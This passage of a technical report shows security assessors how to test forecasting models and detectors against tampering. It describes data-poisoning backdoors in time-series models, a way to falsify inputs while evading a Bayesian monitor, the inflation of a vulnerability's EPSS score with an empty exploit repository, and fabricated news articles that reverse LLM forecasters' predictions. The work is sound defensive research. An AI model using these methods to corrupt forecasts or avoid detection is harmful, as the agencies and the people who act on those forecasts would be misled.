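(The BackTime rows average three types of model and the BadTime rows come from one, and the datasets use different units, so only figures in the same row are comparable.)

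With the trigger present, the poisoned traffic models' forecasts matched the attacker's pattern about as closely as their ordinary forecasts matched the true values. Without the trigger, their error was less than 6% higher than that of clean models. The poisoned weather models were more accurate than clean ones when the trigger was absent, so an agency choosing between the two by accuracy would have selected the poisoned model.

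In both attacks, the false pattern begins at the start of the forecast. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack without this restriction. Its trigger also encodes when the pattern should appear, and the delay can differ between series. In the paper's traffic example, an attacker acts at about 18:00 to make the model forecast congestion on the side roads at about 18:30 and on a main road at about 19:00.

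On the weather data, the better of Liu and colleagues' two versions reduced the average gap from the attacker's pattern to 3.48, compared with 23.22 for BackTime. On one set of traffic data, the gap fell only from 22.04 to 17.21. The test favoured the new attack because it moved the pattern around, and BackTime was designed for a fixed position. The version that did better on the weather data also had an ordinary error of 15.63, against 10.69 for BackTime, a difference an alert customer might notice. Liu and colleagues add that each poisoned model learns only one pattern and that their triggers transfer poorly between kinds of data.

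A small forecast error in the wrong place can do more harm than a large error that changes no decision. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about electricity grids. Its attacker finds the part of the forecast where a change would cost the grid operator most and puts the false pattern there. In the paper's example, this did more damage to operations than BackTime did. An assessor can use a similar method by raising and lowering each part of a forecast by up to 30%, seeing which changes would alter the agency's decision, and concentrating her tests on those parts.

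None of these experiments used conflict data, where the attack would be slower to carry out. Four readings take 20 minutes in this kind of traffic data but four months in a monthly conflict forecast. The attacker would also have to get specific death counts past the people who code the reports, unless they had write access to the input files. Forecasts built on automatic feeds, such as counts of ships or network connections, are closer to the systems in the experiments.

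### Anomaly detectors and repairs

One way to look for these triggers is to run an anomaly detector over the data. Lin and colleagues tried two detectors, measuring how likely each was to give a poisoned stretch a higher anomaly score than a clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65, depending on the data. When Xiang and colleagues repeated the test, the same detectors did better against BackTime on three sets of transformer data, scoring between 0.60 and 0.80. Xiang and colleagues had an interest in making the older attack look conspicuous, but the difference is a reason for an agency to try such detectors on its own data before dismissing them. Against BadTime's triggers, the average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.63.

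The agency could also try to remove any backdoor without first checking whether one exists. Pruning deletes the parts of a neural network that are least active on clean data, because the backdoor may be in them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data, which may erase the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues measured how much of BadTime's effect each method removed, where 0% means the backdoor is intact and 100% means the trigger affects the model no more than it would affect a clean one.

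Pruning 90% of the units in one layer removed between 12% and 34% of the effect. Fine-tuning on 10% of the original training data removed between 29% and 65%, depending on the dataset, and fine-tuning on half of the data removed between 86% and 95%. Fine-tuning on half of the data, however, repeats much of the training that the agency paid a contractor to do. Ordinary accuracy stayed close to that of a clean model throughout, so the agency could not use it to judge whether a repair had worked.

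### Examining the model

Most tests for backdoors come from research on image classifiers. In trigger reconstruction, the tester uses a computer to find, for each possible label, the smallest change that would make the model assign that label to every input. A backdoor lets a small change do this, so a label that needs an unusually small change is suspect. The search may fail if the trigger is large or varies between inputs, as BackTime's does. It would probably also miss Yang and colleagues' trigger, which affects only one family of malware, unless the tester searched each family separately.

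Activation clustering requires the model's training data, which vendors usually don't supply. The tester runs all the examples with one label through the network, records the activity of its inner units and sorts the results into clusters. Poisoned examples may form a small cluster of their own, because the model classifies them by the trigger rather than by the features it uses for the rest. But harmless software is so varied that a small cluster may just be one company's accounting programs.

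Other tests examine the model's weights or, like MNTD, feed it chosen inputs and compare its outputs with those of known clean and poisoned models. The largest public trial of such tests was TrojAI, started in 2019 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. NIST gave research teams sets of trained models, some with backdoors, and scored the teams' detectors on further models. Early rounds used image classifiers, but later ones included classifiers of PDF malware, Android apps and network traffic, making the programme unusually relevant to security prediction.

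The teams relied mainly on weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. They also found "natural Trojans", patterns that act like triggers in models that nobody poisoned. These are real weaknesses because an attacker could exploit them, but they are not evidence of tampering. The teams could practise on many similar models that they knew to be clean or poisoned. Agencies rarely have this advantage; a customs agency, for example, has one model from one vendor. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent competition to find triggers in forecasting models for space operations, which also gave entrants clean data and clean models of the same design.

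### TimeGuard and the older defences

Activation clustering and label-by-label trigger reconstruction don't work on forecasting models, because both tests need a fixed set of labels and a forecast can be any number. Nguyen and colleagues therefore left them out when they adapted 13 other defences to forecasting, and those 13 did poorly.

An attacker usually poisons only some of the time series, so a defence that checks each stretch of time as a whole finds mostly clean data and accepts it. A defence that tries to reconstruct a trigger across all the series recovers only a blurred version. Other defences rely on training speed, because classifiers often learn poisoned examples unusually quickly, but in a forecasting model the errors on poisoned and clean data became almost equal within the first few rounds of training. Three other defences check each input as it arrives. The best of them averaged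 only about 0.55 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, and the slowest took 278 seconds to process 200 inputs that the model alone handled in 2.5 seconds.

Their own defence, TimeGuard, works during training and judges each series separately. It starts with a small pool of data that it treats as reliable and expands the pool as training goes on, to at most half of the total. Data must pass two checks to enter the initial pool. For the first, the defender trains a second model to reconstruct the past from the future. Poisoned stretches tend to be harder to reconstruct this way, because the attacker has linked the trigger to his pattern only in the forward direction. The second check rejects stretches that closely resemble many others, because a backdoor works best when the poisoned examples are alike.

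The table shows results against BackTime on the road-traffic data. Here a larger gap from the attacker's pattern is better, because the defender wants the trigger to fail.

| Defence | Ordinary error | Gap from attacker's pattern with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Filtering out suspicious examples (spectral signatures) | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 18.9 | 18.2 |
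| Planting a harmless backdoor to displace the attacker's (PDB) | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

TimeGuard needed no data known to be clean, unlike fine-tuning and PDB, and training took about 1.6 times as long as usual. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about both checks and designs the poison to pass them. Against this attacker, the gap was 30.6 with TimeGuard and 15.3 without it, so the defence was less effective but still worked.

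The results were weaker on electricity-transformer data, where TimeGuard raised the gap from 0.81 to only 1.44, hardly better than PDB's 1.42, and made ordinary forecasts about 14% less accurate. A large gap also doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, because a forecast can be far from both the attacker's pattern and the true outcome. Against a simpler attack with a random trigger, the gap on the traffic data reached 104.7, about three times what Lin and colleagues measured for clean models on clean inputs. That may mean that the trigger still distorted the forecast, though not in the direction the attacker wanted. An assessor should therefore also measure the error against the true outcome.

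TimeGuard would also need adapting for conflict data. It compares stretches of data by their correlation, which is undefined for a series that never changes, and most places have long runs of months with no deaths. It also cannot help a customer who receives a finished model from a contractor, which is the situation BadTime exploits.

### The limits of any test

Better software will not remove all of these weaknesses. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without making a further assumption about the data.

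Suppose 500 harmless files in a training set all contain the same odd string of characters. A small software company may put the string in everything it sells, or an attacker may have added it as a trigger. The files, their labels and the trained model could be identical in both cases. Any test that uses only the data and the model would then give the same result for both, so it would be wrong about one of them.

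Every practical detector therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not. Trigger reconstruction relies on triggers being small, activation clustering on poisoned examples looking different inside the model, and TimeGuard on poisoned examples looking alike. The detector proposed by Khaddaj and colleagues relies on the trigger being the strongest feature in the data. An attacker who knows the defender's assumption can try to break it, as Yang and colleagues did with a trigger that works for only one family. The assessor should record each test's assumption, use several tests with different assumptions, and report a clean result as "no trigger of this kind found".

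In a related result, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no training method can protect every group from subpopulation attacks. The proof applies to models whose predictions about a group depend mainly on the training examples from that group. For example, if a training set has 40 genuine records of an unusual kind of connection, all correctly labelled malicious, an attacker could add 41 similar records labelled harmless. A model that follows the majority will then learn the wrong answer, but a training method that trusted the minority would go wrong wherever the minority labels were the mistaken ones.

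The smallest groups are the easiest to attack. Those 41 false records make up about 0.04% of a training set of 100,000. A security agency has few genuine examples for rare kinds of attack and quiet border districts, and these may be the cases where a missed threat matters most.

Both results concern what anyone can learn from the data and the model alone. Outside information can show which of the two explanations is right, for example if all 500 files with the odd string came from one anonymous account in the same week, or if an analyst can confirm the 40 genuine records by hand.

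## Testing detectors and numerical forecasts against false inputs

An attacker who controls a model's inputs can make it give wrong answers even if it learned from clean data and contains no backdoor. Manipulating inputs is also faster than poisoning the training data, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for the next retraining or hope that a vendor selects his files for training. If one attempt fails, he can try again within the hour.

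Much of the research on such attacks concerns images, where changes too faint for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel an object. Those results apply poorly to malware and network traffic, because the altered malware or traffic must still carry out the attack.

### Altering an attack without breaking it

A photograph remains recognizable if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker, so an attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate which way to shift each pixel and change them all at once. Changing every byte of a program would probably break it, since a single wrong byte can make it crash.

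Network traffic has its own constraints. Detectors often summarise a connection by its duration and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction, and these figures depend on one another. An ordinary Ethernet packet carries at most about 1,500 bytes, so a connection of ten packets cannot have moved a megabyte. The attacker also controls only his own end of the connection. An intruder stealing two gigabytes can slow the transfer or split it into a thousand small connections, but he still has to send two gigabytes out of the network, or somewhat less if he compresses the data.

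A malware author can add code that never runs or request permissions that his app never uses. He can't remove the instructions that encrypt the victim's files, although he may be able to disguise them. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually keep their changes small so that a person won't notice them, but users don't look at a program's bytes, so a malware author can add as much as he likes. The people who blurred logos to get past a phishing detector also didn't limit themselves to changes that a person wouldn't notice.

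An assessor who reads that an attack evaded a malware detector 95% of the time should find out what the researchers altered. The figure describes a real threat if they changed real files and confirmed that the malware still ran. But if they changed only the numbers in a list of features, some of the altered lists may describe programs that nobody could write.

### Raising the score of a software flaw

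Exploit prediction lacks this protection because many of its inputs are things people publish about a flaw, and an empty claim can count as much as a true one. Jacobs and colleagues found that published exploit code was the group of features with the most influence on version 3 of EPSS. The most influential single feature was the number of references in the flaw's CVE entry. Exploit code came from three sites. In 2022, GitHub, where anyone can open a repository, gained 1,591 exploits, while the other two sites gained 290 combined. The GitHub feature is a yes-or-no value, so one repository is enough to switch it on.

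Researchers had considered such false signals years earlier. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș (2015) built a model to detect from Twitter which flaws attackers were exploiting. They collected a year of tweets that mentioned CVEs and found evidence of real attacks on 77 of 5,865 newly disclosed flaws, or 1.3%. According to Dumitraș (2015), using tweets made detection about ten times as precise as it could be with vulnerability databases alone. But 90% of the flaws appeared in fewer than 50 tweets, so a few dozen false tweets could outnumber the genuine ones for most flaws.

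Sabottke and colleagues called people who post false information a realistic threat to any system that accepts input from all Twitter users, and simulated three types of attacker. The weakest posts random vulnerability numbers with random security words. A stronger attacker knows which words the model counts, and uses fake accounts to make tweets about unexploited vulnerabilities look like tweets about exploited ones. The strongest also buys or builds accounts with convincing followers. None of them can stop real victims from tweeting, and even the strongest cannot fake an account's creation date or verification badge. All three can poison the training data as well as manipulate the live inputs.

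These adversaries give a rough ranking of how hard each feature is to fake. Words cost almost nothing, followers cost money, and an old account is hard to get. A developer can use the ranking to decide which features to trust, but has to keep it current. Twitter, for example, has sold its verification badge to subscribers since late 2022.

In *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, Ikar (2024) describes what seems to be the first public attempt to move a real EPSS score, which he carried out for the security vendor Morphisec. He chose CVE-2017-1235, an old flaw with no exploit code on GitHub and few mentions on Twitter. He posted ChatGPT-written tweets about it and created a GitHub repository whose name advertised an exploit but contained only an empty Python file. The flaw's score rose from 0.1 to 0.14, and its rank from the 41st percentile to the 51st.

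Ikar presents the scores as probabilities, but they are almost certainly percentages. In the December 2022 test by Jacobs and colleagues, only 7.3% of flaws had a probability of 0.088 or more, so a flaw with a probability of 0.1 would have ranked above the 90th percentile, not at the 41st. The probability probably rose from 0.001 to 0.0014. A company that fixes every flaw with a probability of 0.1 or more would have ignored this one both times, because even the new score was only about one-seventieth of that threshold. The rank moved a long way only because so many flaws have scores close to zero.

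The test also had no control. Ikar notes that the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier, which makes a coincidence unlikely. Watching fifty similar flaws that he left alone would have shown how often such scores change without interference.

The tweets may have contributed nothing. Cyentia's *The Death of Infosec Twitter* (2023) records that the collection of tweets for work on EPSS ended on 12 July 2023, after Twitter cut off free access and 17 months before Ikar published his result. If nobody had restored the feed, the empty repository alone produced that result, and the attack would take even less effort than he supposed. The stream had also become easier to flood by the time collection ended. Excluding automated announcements, Cyentia counted more than 500 tweets a day about CVEs at first and only 66 in the last two weeks.

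Two versions of EPSS have appeared since Ikar's test. Version 4 dropped a handful of unnamed sources that had stopped updating. For version 5, Empirical Security improved the classifier that finds and categorises published exploit code, so an empty file might no longer pass as exploit code. The company presents both changes as improvements in accuracy, not as a response to manipulation. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on either version. An agency could repeat it cheaply, with FIRST's agreement, on a few flaws in software that nobody uses any more.

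Manipulating these inputs mostly produces false alarms. An attacker can add a repository, but he can't delete exploit code that others have published, so he will struggle to lower the score of a flaw he is exploiting. He could still push it down the queue by raising the scores of other flaws. If a company fixes the 50 highest-scoring flaws each month and his is number 45, moving six lower-ranked flaws above it takes it off that month's list. In Ikar's test, one empty file did not come close to moving a flaw that far. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that attackers might more simply look up the published scores and choose flaws that defenders are ignoring, though the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone does so.

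### Moving a forecast within ordinary noise

The best measurements of the effects of false sensor data come from weather forecasting. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a Google model that predicts the weather from two recent snapshots of the atmosphere. Each snapshot has more than five million values on a grid of 65,160 points. Meteorologists produce it by combining readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with the previous short-range forecast. The snapshot always contains small errors, and the attack's changes are small enough to pass for them.

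The researchers assumed an adversary who controls one of roughly a hundred weather satellites and has a full copy of the model, which is realistic because Google has published it. The adversary could increase the noise in the snapshots by at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the usual error. The researchers used a computer to search within that limit for the changes that would most alter the forecast for a chosen city two days later. They repeated this for 100 cities, each time aiming for a forecast extreme enough to fall in the top 1% for that city.

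| Target | Noise increase needed for a false extreme | Average change in forecast at the 0.25% limit | Chance of detecting the false extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 metres per second | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Precipitation over 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

The detection figures are for a defender who knows the normal error exactly, which no real forecaster does. Imgrund and colleagues also simulated attacks that hid real disasters. The forecast for Cyclone Amphan in 2020 lost all its rain over the target region, and Hurricane Katrina's predicted path no longer led to New Orleans. The change was more obvious for the European heat wave of 2006, where the altered forecast gave parts of the North Sea coast temperatures between 5 and 10 °C in midsummer.

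The paper's summary describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the paper's percentages refer to the added noise, not to the share of readings that changed. The attack could alter values all over the grid. The researchers also altered the finished snapshot directly, whereas a real attacker would have to alter satellite readings and get the changes through the process that combines them with readings from other sources. The attacker would have to keep doing this, because forecasters run the model again every few hours.

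A network-monitoring centre that combines readings from thousands of sensors, some run by partners it does not fully trust, is in much the same position as a weather service. Imgrund and colleagues suggest checking any forecast of extreme weather against a traditional physics-based model, but point out that nobody would run the check if an attack had hidden a storm by making the forecast look calm. An agency that reviews only its high threat forecasts could likewise miss an attack that made a forecast falsely low.

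The size of the effect probably does not carry over to conflict forecasting. The weather attack spreads tiny changes over millions of continuous values, while the smallest possible change to a death count is one death, and most counts are zero. But conflict forecasters have no equivalent of the physics model to check against.

### Deceiving the monitor as well

An agency might hope to notice false inputs because they surprise the model. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, shows how an attacker can avoid causing surprise. Such a model revises its estimates with every new observation, so the line between training data and inputs almost disappears. The defender in his examples also runs a monitor. At each step it computes a ratio H, the probability that the current model gave the latest observation divided by the probability under a looser alternative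 model. It then updates a running score,

V = H × min(1, previous V),

and raises an alarm when V falls below a set level. Three mildly surprising observations in a row, each with an H of 0.5, bring V down from 1 to 0.125, so the monitor catches slow trouble as well as sudden shocks.

One of the examples concerns a supermarket that uses past sales to decide how much stock to buy for a weekend. With honest data, the best order was 136 units. The attacker, who can falsify three weeks of sales figures, wanted the shop to order too little. He first looked for the smallest total change to the figures that would cut the order to 116, and this set off the monitor. He then looked for the change that would disturb the monitor least. The answer was to make weekend sales decline gradually, so that each low figure agreed with what the model had come to expect. The order again fell to 116 and there was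 no alarm. (Naveiro gives the attacker's goal as a cut of at least 20%, but 116 is only about 15% below 136.)

The result rests on two worked examples in which the attacker is an insider who knows the model, the data and the defender's costs. Still, it shows that a tester could easily go wrong by assuming that an attack limited to small changes is also limited to changes that escape notice. A police post that wanted a low forecast for its district could report slightly fewer incidents each month, and a monitor that compares each month only with the model's latest expectations might never flag the change. Comparing the figures with those from a year earlier, or with a neighbouring post's, would give a better chance of detecting the decline.

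### False reports of violence

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers fed deliberately falsified event records to VIEWS or another conflict early-warning system and measured the change in its forecasts. There also appears to be none for forecasts built on the two best-known collections of event data, Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED) and the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT). ACLED's researchers code violence and protests from press reports and local sources, while GDELT uses software to code news articles. In his survey of event prediction, Zhao lists corrupted inputs as an open challenge and notes that automatic coding introduces numerous errors, but he is concerned more with accidental errors than with deliberate falsification.

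The data are biased even when nobody sets out to mislead a model. Violence is more likely to enter the record where there are journalists and working telephones. Armies tend to understate their own losses and exaggerate the enemy's. A government can also lower the count for a district without publishing anything false, simply by keeping reporters out, so an adversary here can remove evidence as well as add it. The two collections probably have different weaknesses. A hundred copies of one false story might register as several events in an automatic system, whereas a human coder would be more likely to recognise a single story but could still believe it. (False ship positions would enter by another route, through the sensors.)

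These biases help to set realistic limits for a test. For example, the Uppsala programme publishes low, best and high estimates of the deaths in each event, and an attacker could plausibly shift the best estimate to either end of that range. The biases cannot show how far an attacker could move a forecast, because ordinary gaps in reporting do not all push one district's figure in the direction the attacker wants.

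### Finding the worst case

An assessor can test a numerical forecast in five steps.

1. For each input, write down the lowest and highest values that an adversary could plausibly make it show, using the threat model. Leave inputs that he can't reach at their true values.
2. Rule out combinations that could not occur together, such as more deaths in a district than in the whole province.
3. Search within these limits for the inputs that give the highest forecast and those that give the lowest.
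4. Make random changes within the same limits, to see how much the forecast would move through ordinary error.
5. Report the highest and lowest forecasts beside the normal one, and state whether either would change the agency's decision.

Suppose an office forecasts the chance of a clash in one border district next month from d, the number of deaths reported there in the past three months, and q, an automatic count of protests. Its model is

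log-odds = −4 + 0.9 ln(1 + d) + 0.6 ln(1 + q),

and a probability is odds / (1 + odds). This month d is 3 and q is 10, which gives a forecast of 21%. The office sends observers at 30%. The assessor judges that an adversary could shift the reported deaths to anything from 0 to 8. He could also raise the protest count to 30 by getting false stories republished, but could not lower it.

| Inputs the adversary can alter | Lowest forecast | Highest forecast |
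|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 21% |
| Reported deaths | 7% | 36% |
| Protest count | 21% | 33% |
| Both | 7% | 51% |

Either input alone is enough to make the office send observers to a quiet district. To guard against this, the office could confirm the recent deaths by telephone before acting on any forecast between 20% and 50%. Low forecasts also need a check. If the true inputs justified a forecast of 36%, an adversary who hid all the deaths would lower it to 7%, and the office would send no observers.

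The search was easy here because each input always moves the forecast in one direction, so the highest and lowest forecasts occur at the inputs' limits. A model built from trees or a neural network may produce its most extreme forecast between those limits. With 20 inputs, testing just the two limits of each means more than a million combinations. The assessor will then have to use an optimiser, and should report the result only as the worst case found, since the optimiser may have missed a worse one.

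When testing a detector, the assessor limits which edits are allowed instead of setting ranges of numbers. She takes malicious files or recorded attacks that the detector catches, applies edits that an attacker could make, and runs each edited version on an isolated machine to confirm that it still does damage. She then reports recall on the edited attacks that still work alongside recall on the originals.

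### Hardening the model and what it costs

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training process. For each training example, the computer finds the permitted change that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the model to give the right answer on the changed example. In symbols, the developer chooses the parameters θ to minimise the average of

max L(x + δ, y; θ), taken over all permitted changes δ,

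where x is the example, y its label and L the error. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long. Imgrund and colleagues think that this would probably be too expensive for a large weather model, or would make its forecasts worse.

Suppose the detector that examines 1,000,000 events a day, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, uses a single suspicion score that follows a bell curve of the same width for threats and harmless events. Suppose also that an attacker can lower the score of his own traffic by one standard deviation. Recall then falls from 90% to 61%. The developer can restore it to 90% under attack by lowering the alarm threshold by the same amount, but this raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to about 1.8%. The analysts would then receive more than 18,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, whether or not anyone was attacking.

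Real detectors use many features, and adversarial training can shift the model's weight to those that an attacker can't easily alter. The detector then loses whatever accuracy the other features added when it wasn't under attack. A simpler way to get part of the benefit is to constrain the model so that adding something to a file can never make it look safer, which stops attackers from disguising malware by padding it with harmless code. But the model also can't use real signs that a file is harmless, so it will probably flag more legitimate programs.

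Randomised smoothing works on a finished model, though the model usually needs training on noisy data to do well. The defender makes many copies of each input, adds random noise to every copy, runs the model on all of them and takes a majority vote. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, then no change to the input smaller than

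R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares across all the inputs. With p at 99%, R is 2.33σ. With p at 90%, it is 1.28σ. More noise widens the guarantee but also blurs the details that the model needs, so p falls and the model makes more mistakes on honest inputs. A thousand copies of each of a million daily events would also mean a billion runs of the model a day.

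The method can also protect a numerical forecast if the defender takes the median of the noisy forecasts instead of a vote. If an attacker has moved the inputs by half of σ, the median that honest inputs would have given must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy forecasts, and the defender can publish that range beside the median. Bell-curve noise suits sensor readings better than death counts or yes-or-no features such as the presence of exploit code, which need other kinds of noise and other formulas. The guarantee also covers only changes up to R, which a malware author who can add unlimited code to a file can easily exceed.

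## Testing language-model forecasters against false reports

An assessor can test a numerical forecast by setting a lowest and highest value for each input, but news articles have no such limits. An article can report an invented mobilisation or ceasefire, and a forecaster built on a language model will process it alongside the genuine news. To test such a system, the assessor has to plant false articles in a copy of the news archive and see how the forecasts change. Two preprints (papers posted before peer review) from late 2026 did this without putting anything on the live web. Lu and Zhang used small open models in September, and Zhang and Stadie used frontier models in November.

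### From question to probability

The forecasters that Lu and Zhang attacked work in five steps.

1. The model writes five search queries about the question.
2. A search program compares the queries, and the question itself, with an archive of 17.4 million news articles. It returns the 20 closest matches from the 60 days before the forecast date.
3. The model rates the relevance of each article from 1 to 6, and the system keeps up to ten articles that score 4 or more.
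4. The model reduces each of these articles to at most eight bullet points.
5. The model reads the bullet points, lists reasons for and against, and gives a probability. It does this five times with some randomness, and the system reports the median.

A false article has to get through the search and the relevance rating, which it does easily. The search found 84% of the planted articles, and the model gave them an average relevance of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. Planted articles rate higher because the attacker writes them to address the forecasting question, whereas reporters write about whatever has happened.

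The median in the last step reduces random variation among the five forecasts but gives little protection against a false article, because all five draw on the same bullet points. Other systems use the mean, which is easier to move. If one of ten forecasts rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the mean rises by 0.08, while the median hardly changes.

### One fabricated article

Lu and Zhang took 500 questions from prediction platforms whose outcomes were already known and used a small language model to write false articles about them. In the simplest attack, every article supported the answer "yes", and only forecasts that had started below 0.5 were counted. One article per question pushed 56% of these forecasts above 0.5, three articles pushed 70%, five pushed 74% and ten pushed 89%. In one case, the forecaster raised its probability that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by 30 June from 15% to 85% after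 reading false reports of a government draft. The market price at the time implied a probability of 1%.

Those figures come from the weaker of two forecasters that used the same model. The stronger one had instructions to emphasize base rates and distrust reports from a single source, and it kept at most five articles, each with a relevance of 5 or more. Five false articles, each arguing against its original forecast, flipped 73% of its forecasts and worsened its Brier score from 0.184 to 0.372. The stricter relevance filter helped the attacker because it removed genuine articles at a higher rate than false ones. The stronger forecaster kept an average of 3.7 false articles out of a maximum of five, while the weaker one kept 4.1 out of a maximum of ten.

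Some of these forecasts would have changed without any false claims. When the weaker forecaster ran twice on the same news, 12% of its forecasts flipped. Adding any article on the topic may also change a forecast, so Lu and Zhang ran a placebo test with five articles per question that gave equal weight to both outcomes. These neutral articles worsened the stronger forecaster's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.227. About 0.04 of the main attack's effect on the score therefore came from adding articles on the topic, and about 0.15 from the false claims.

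The 56% figure needs a similar correction. Five neutral articles raised 30% of the weaker forecaster's eligible forecasts above 0.5. If one neutral article raises no more forecasts above 0.5 than five do, the false claim accounts for at least 26 of the 56 percentage points.

Lu and Zhang found that publisher labels made almost no difference to how far articles shifted the model's forecasts. They gave the same articles three different sets of labels, and the average shift in probability was 0.215 with the names of major news agencies, 0.212 with obscure websites and 0.214 with the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. This is probably because no instruction tells the model to identify an article's publisher, and the final forecast is based on bullet points about the article's content. An attacker therefore does not need to impersonate Reuters, and an agency that wants to give some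 publishers more weight has to do so outside the model.

The attack worked less well on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which concern more distant events and define outcomes in more detail. Five articles flipped 58% of those forecasts, compared with 74% for the largest platform. Only 57 questions came from Metaculus, so this is weak evidence that careful wording helps.

### Frontier models and deployed designs

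Zhang and Stadie found little sign that larger models are harder to mislead with false reports than the models Lu and Zhang tested, which had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested attacks on forecasts for 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. The five models were GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20 and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3, though not every model was used in every test. For each question, the researchers chose in advance which way to push the forecast and had another language model write one report of an invented event that supported that direction.

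In one set of tests, the researchers placed the false article first among the five passages that the model read. Among forecasts that had opposed the article, 82% of those about share prices and 74% of those on prediction-market questions reversed. When the researchers repeated the share-price forecasts without a false article, 17% reversed. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of share-price decisions, compared with 64% for the fabricated one. Forecasts about politics, the subject closest to an agency's own questions, reversed in 88% of cases, compared with 51% for sports.

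The models have no way to check reports of events that happened after their training ended. When Zhang and Stadie tested them on single passages, they flagged 98% of the fabricated ones but also 46% of the genuine ones. They did much better when told that exactly one of five passages was false, identifying it 94% of the time, but a working forecaster never has that information.

In the other tests, the researchers added the article to the archive and let each system search for itself. They rebuilt two deployed systems from published descriptions: Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and a system from xAI, the maker of Grok, that averages eight independent forecasts. The table gives the results for political questions.

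| System | Opposing forecasts reversed with the article placed in context | Runs in which the system's own search found the article | Opposing forecasts reversed after the system's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search and one forecast | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster design | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| Grok design | 77% | 97% | 74% |

The simple forecaster usually failed to find the article, but it was the easiest to mislead when it did. Each of the ten agents in the AIA design writes its own queries and can run six searches, so if one agent misses an article, another will probably find it. On share-price questions, the two deployed designs found the article in 88% and 90% of runs. Thorough search makes these systems good forecasters, but it also exposes them to more false reports.

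In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA design's supervising agent noted in its written reasoning that the evidence for the event came from one report or that the event was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor replaces the average of the agents' forecasts only when it is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. The choice of model had a much larger effect. On share-price questions with the article in context, the AIA design reversed 54% of opposing forecasts with three of the models and 96% with Grok 4.20. An agency should therefore repeat its tests whenever a vendor changes the underlying model.

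The retrieval rates may be higher than they would be on the open web, because Zhang and Stadie replaced live search with archives of only about 2,900 to 4,500 passages. Lu and Zhang's 84% is some evidence that the problem also exists in larger collections, since 60 days of their archive would hold about two million articles if they were spread evenly over time. A frozen archive also contains no reactions to a false report. A ministry accused of shelling a village would issue a denial within hours, and the forecaster might read that too.

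No test included such a denial, but Zhang and Stadie tried pairs of invented articles that argued opposite ways about the same stock. Forecasts followed the original article in 44% of cases, compared with 86% when it appeared alone. The model did not become more cautious, since only 31% of its forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 68% when there were no false articles. Its written reasoning mentioned the conflict in 83% of cases but never hedged on the direction. An agency therefore can't count on a cautious forecast when reports conflict.

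The effect was weaker for longer-range forecasts. In a separate set of share-price questions, one article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next 7 days and 54% of those for the next 30. Conflict forecasts made months ahead may be harder to change, though neither study tested any.

### Why average accuracy barely changed

In Zhang and Stadie's main share-price test, accuracy rose slightly under attack, from 48% of directions right to 52%, so an agency that scores its forecasts might not see a drop during an attack. The table separates the questions by whether the false article happened to point the right way.

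| Questions | Right before the attack | Right after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Article pointed the wrong way (87) | 50.4% | 14.9% |
| Article pointed the right way (96) | 45.6% | 86.0% |
| All (183) | 47.9% | 52.2% |

The researchers chose which way each article pointed without knowing the actual outcomes, so the articles were right about half of the time. The forecaster mostly followed the articles, so it was also right about half of the time. Anyone acting on its forecasts would usually have been acting on predictions chosen by the attacker.

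The changes cancelled almost completely, partly because the forecaster was no better than a coin toss to begin with. A forecaster that is normally right 80% of the time would get noticeably worse if somebody attacked every question. But if an attacker targets only 20 of 500 questions, and the forecasts on those 20 are then right half of the time, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 78.8%. That drop is smaller than the 1.8 points by which accuracy typically varies by chance. A government planning a raid knows which answer is false, so the errors it causes would not cancel, but it needs to change only one forecast, which would barely affect overall accuracy.

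Accuracy can even improve during an attack. When Lu and Zhang planted five false articles per question in favour of "no", they flipped 65% of the stronger forecaster's eligible forecasts, yet its Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.177. About 85% of the questions resolved to "no", and the forecaster's probabilities had been too high, so lowering them improved its accuracy overall. Most questions in a conflict early-warning system also resolve to "no". An adversary who wants low forecasts could therefore improve the system's score while causing it to miss the one clash that matters to him.

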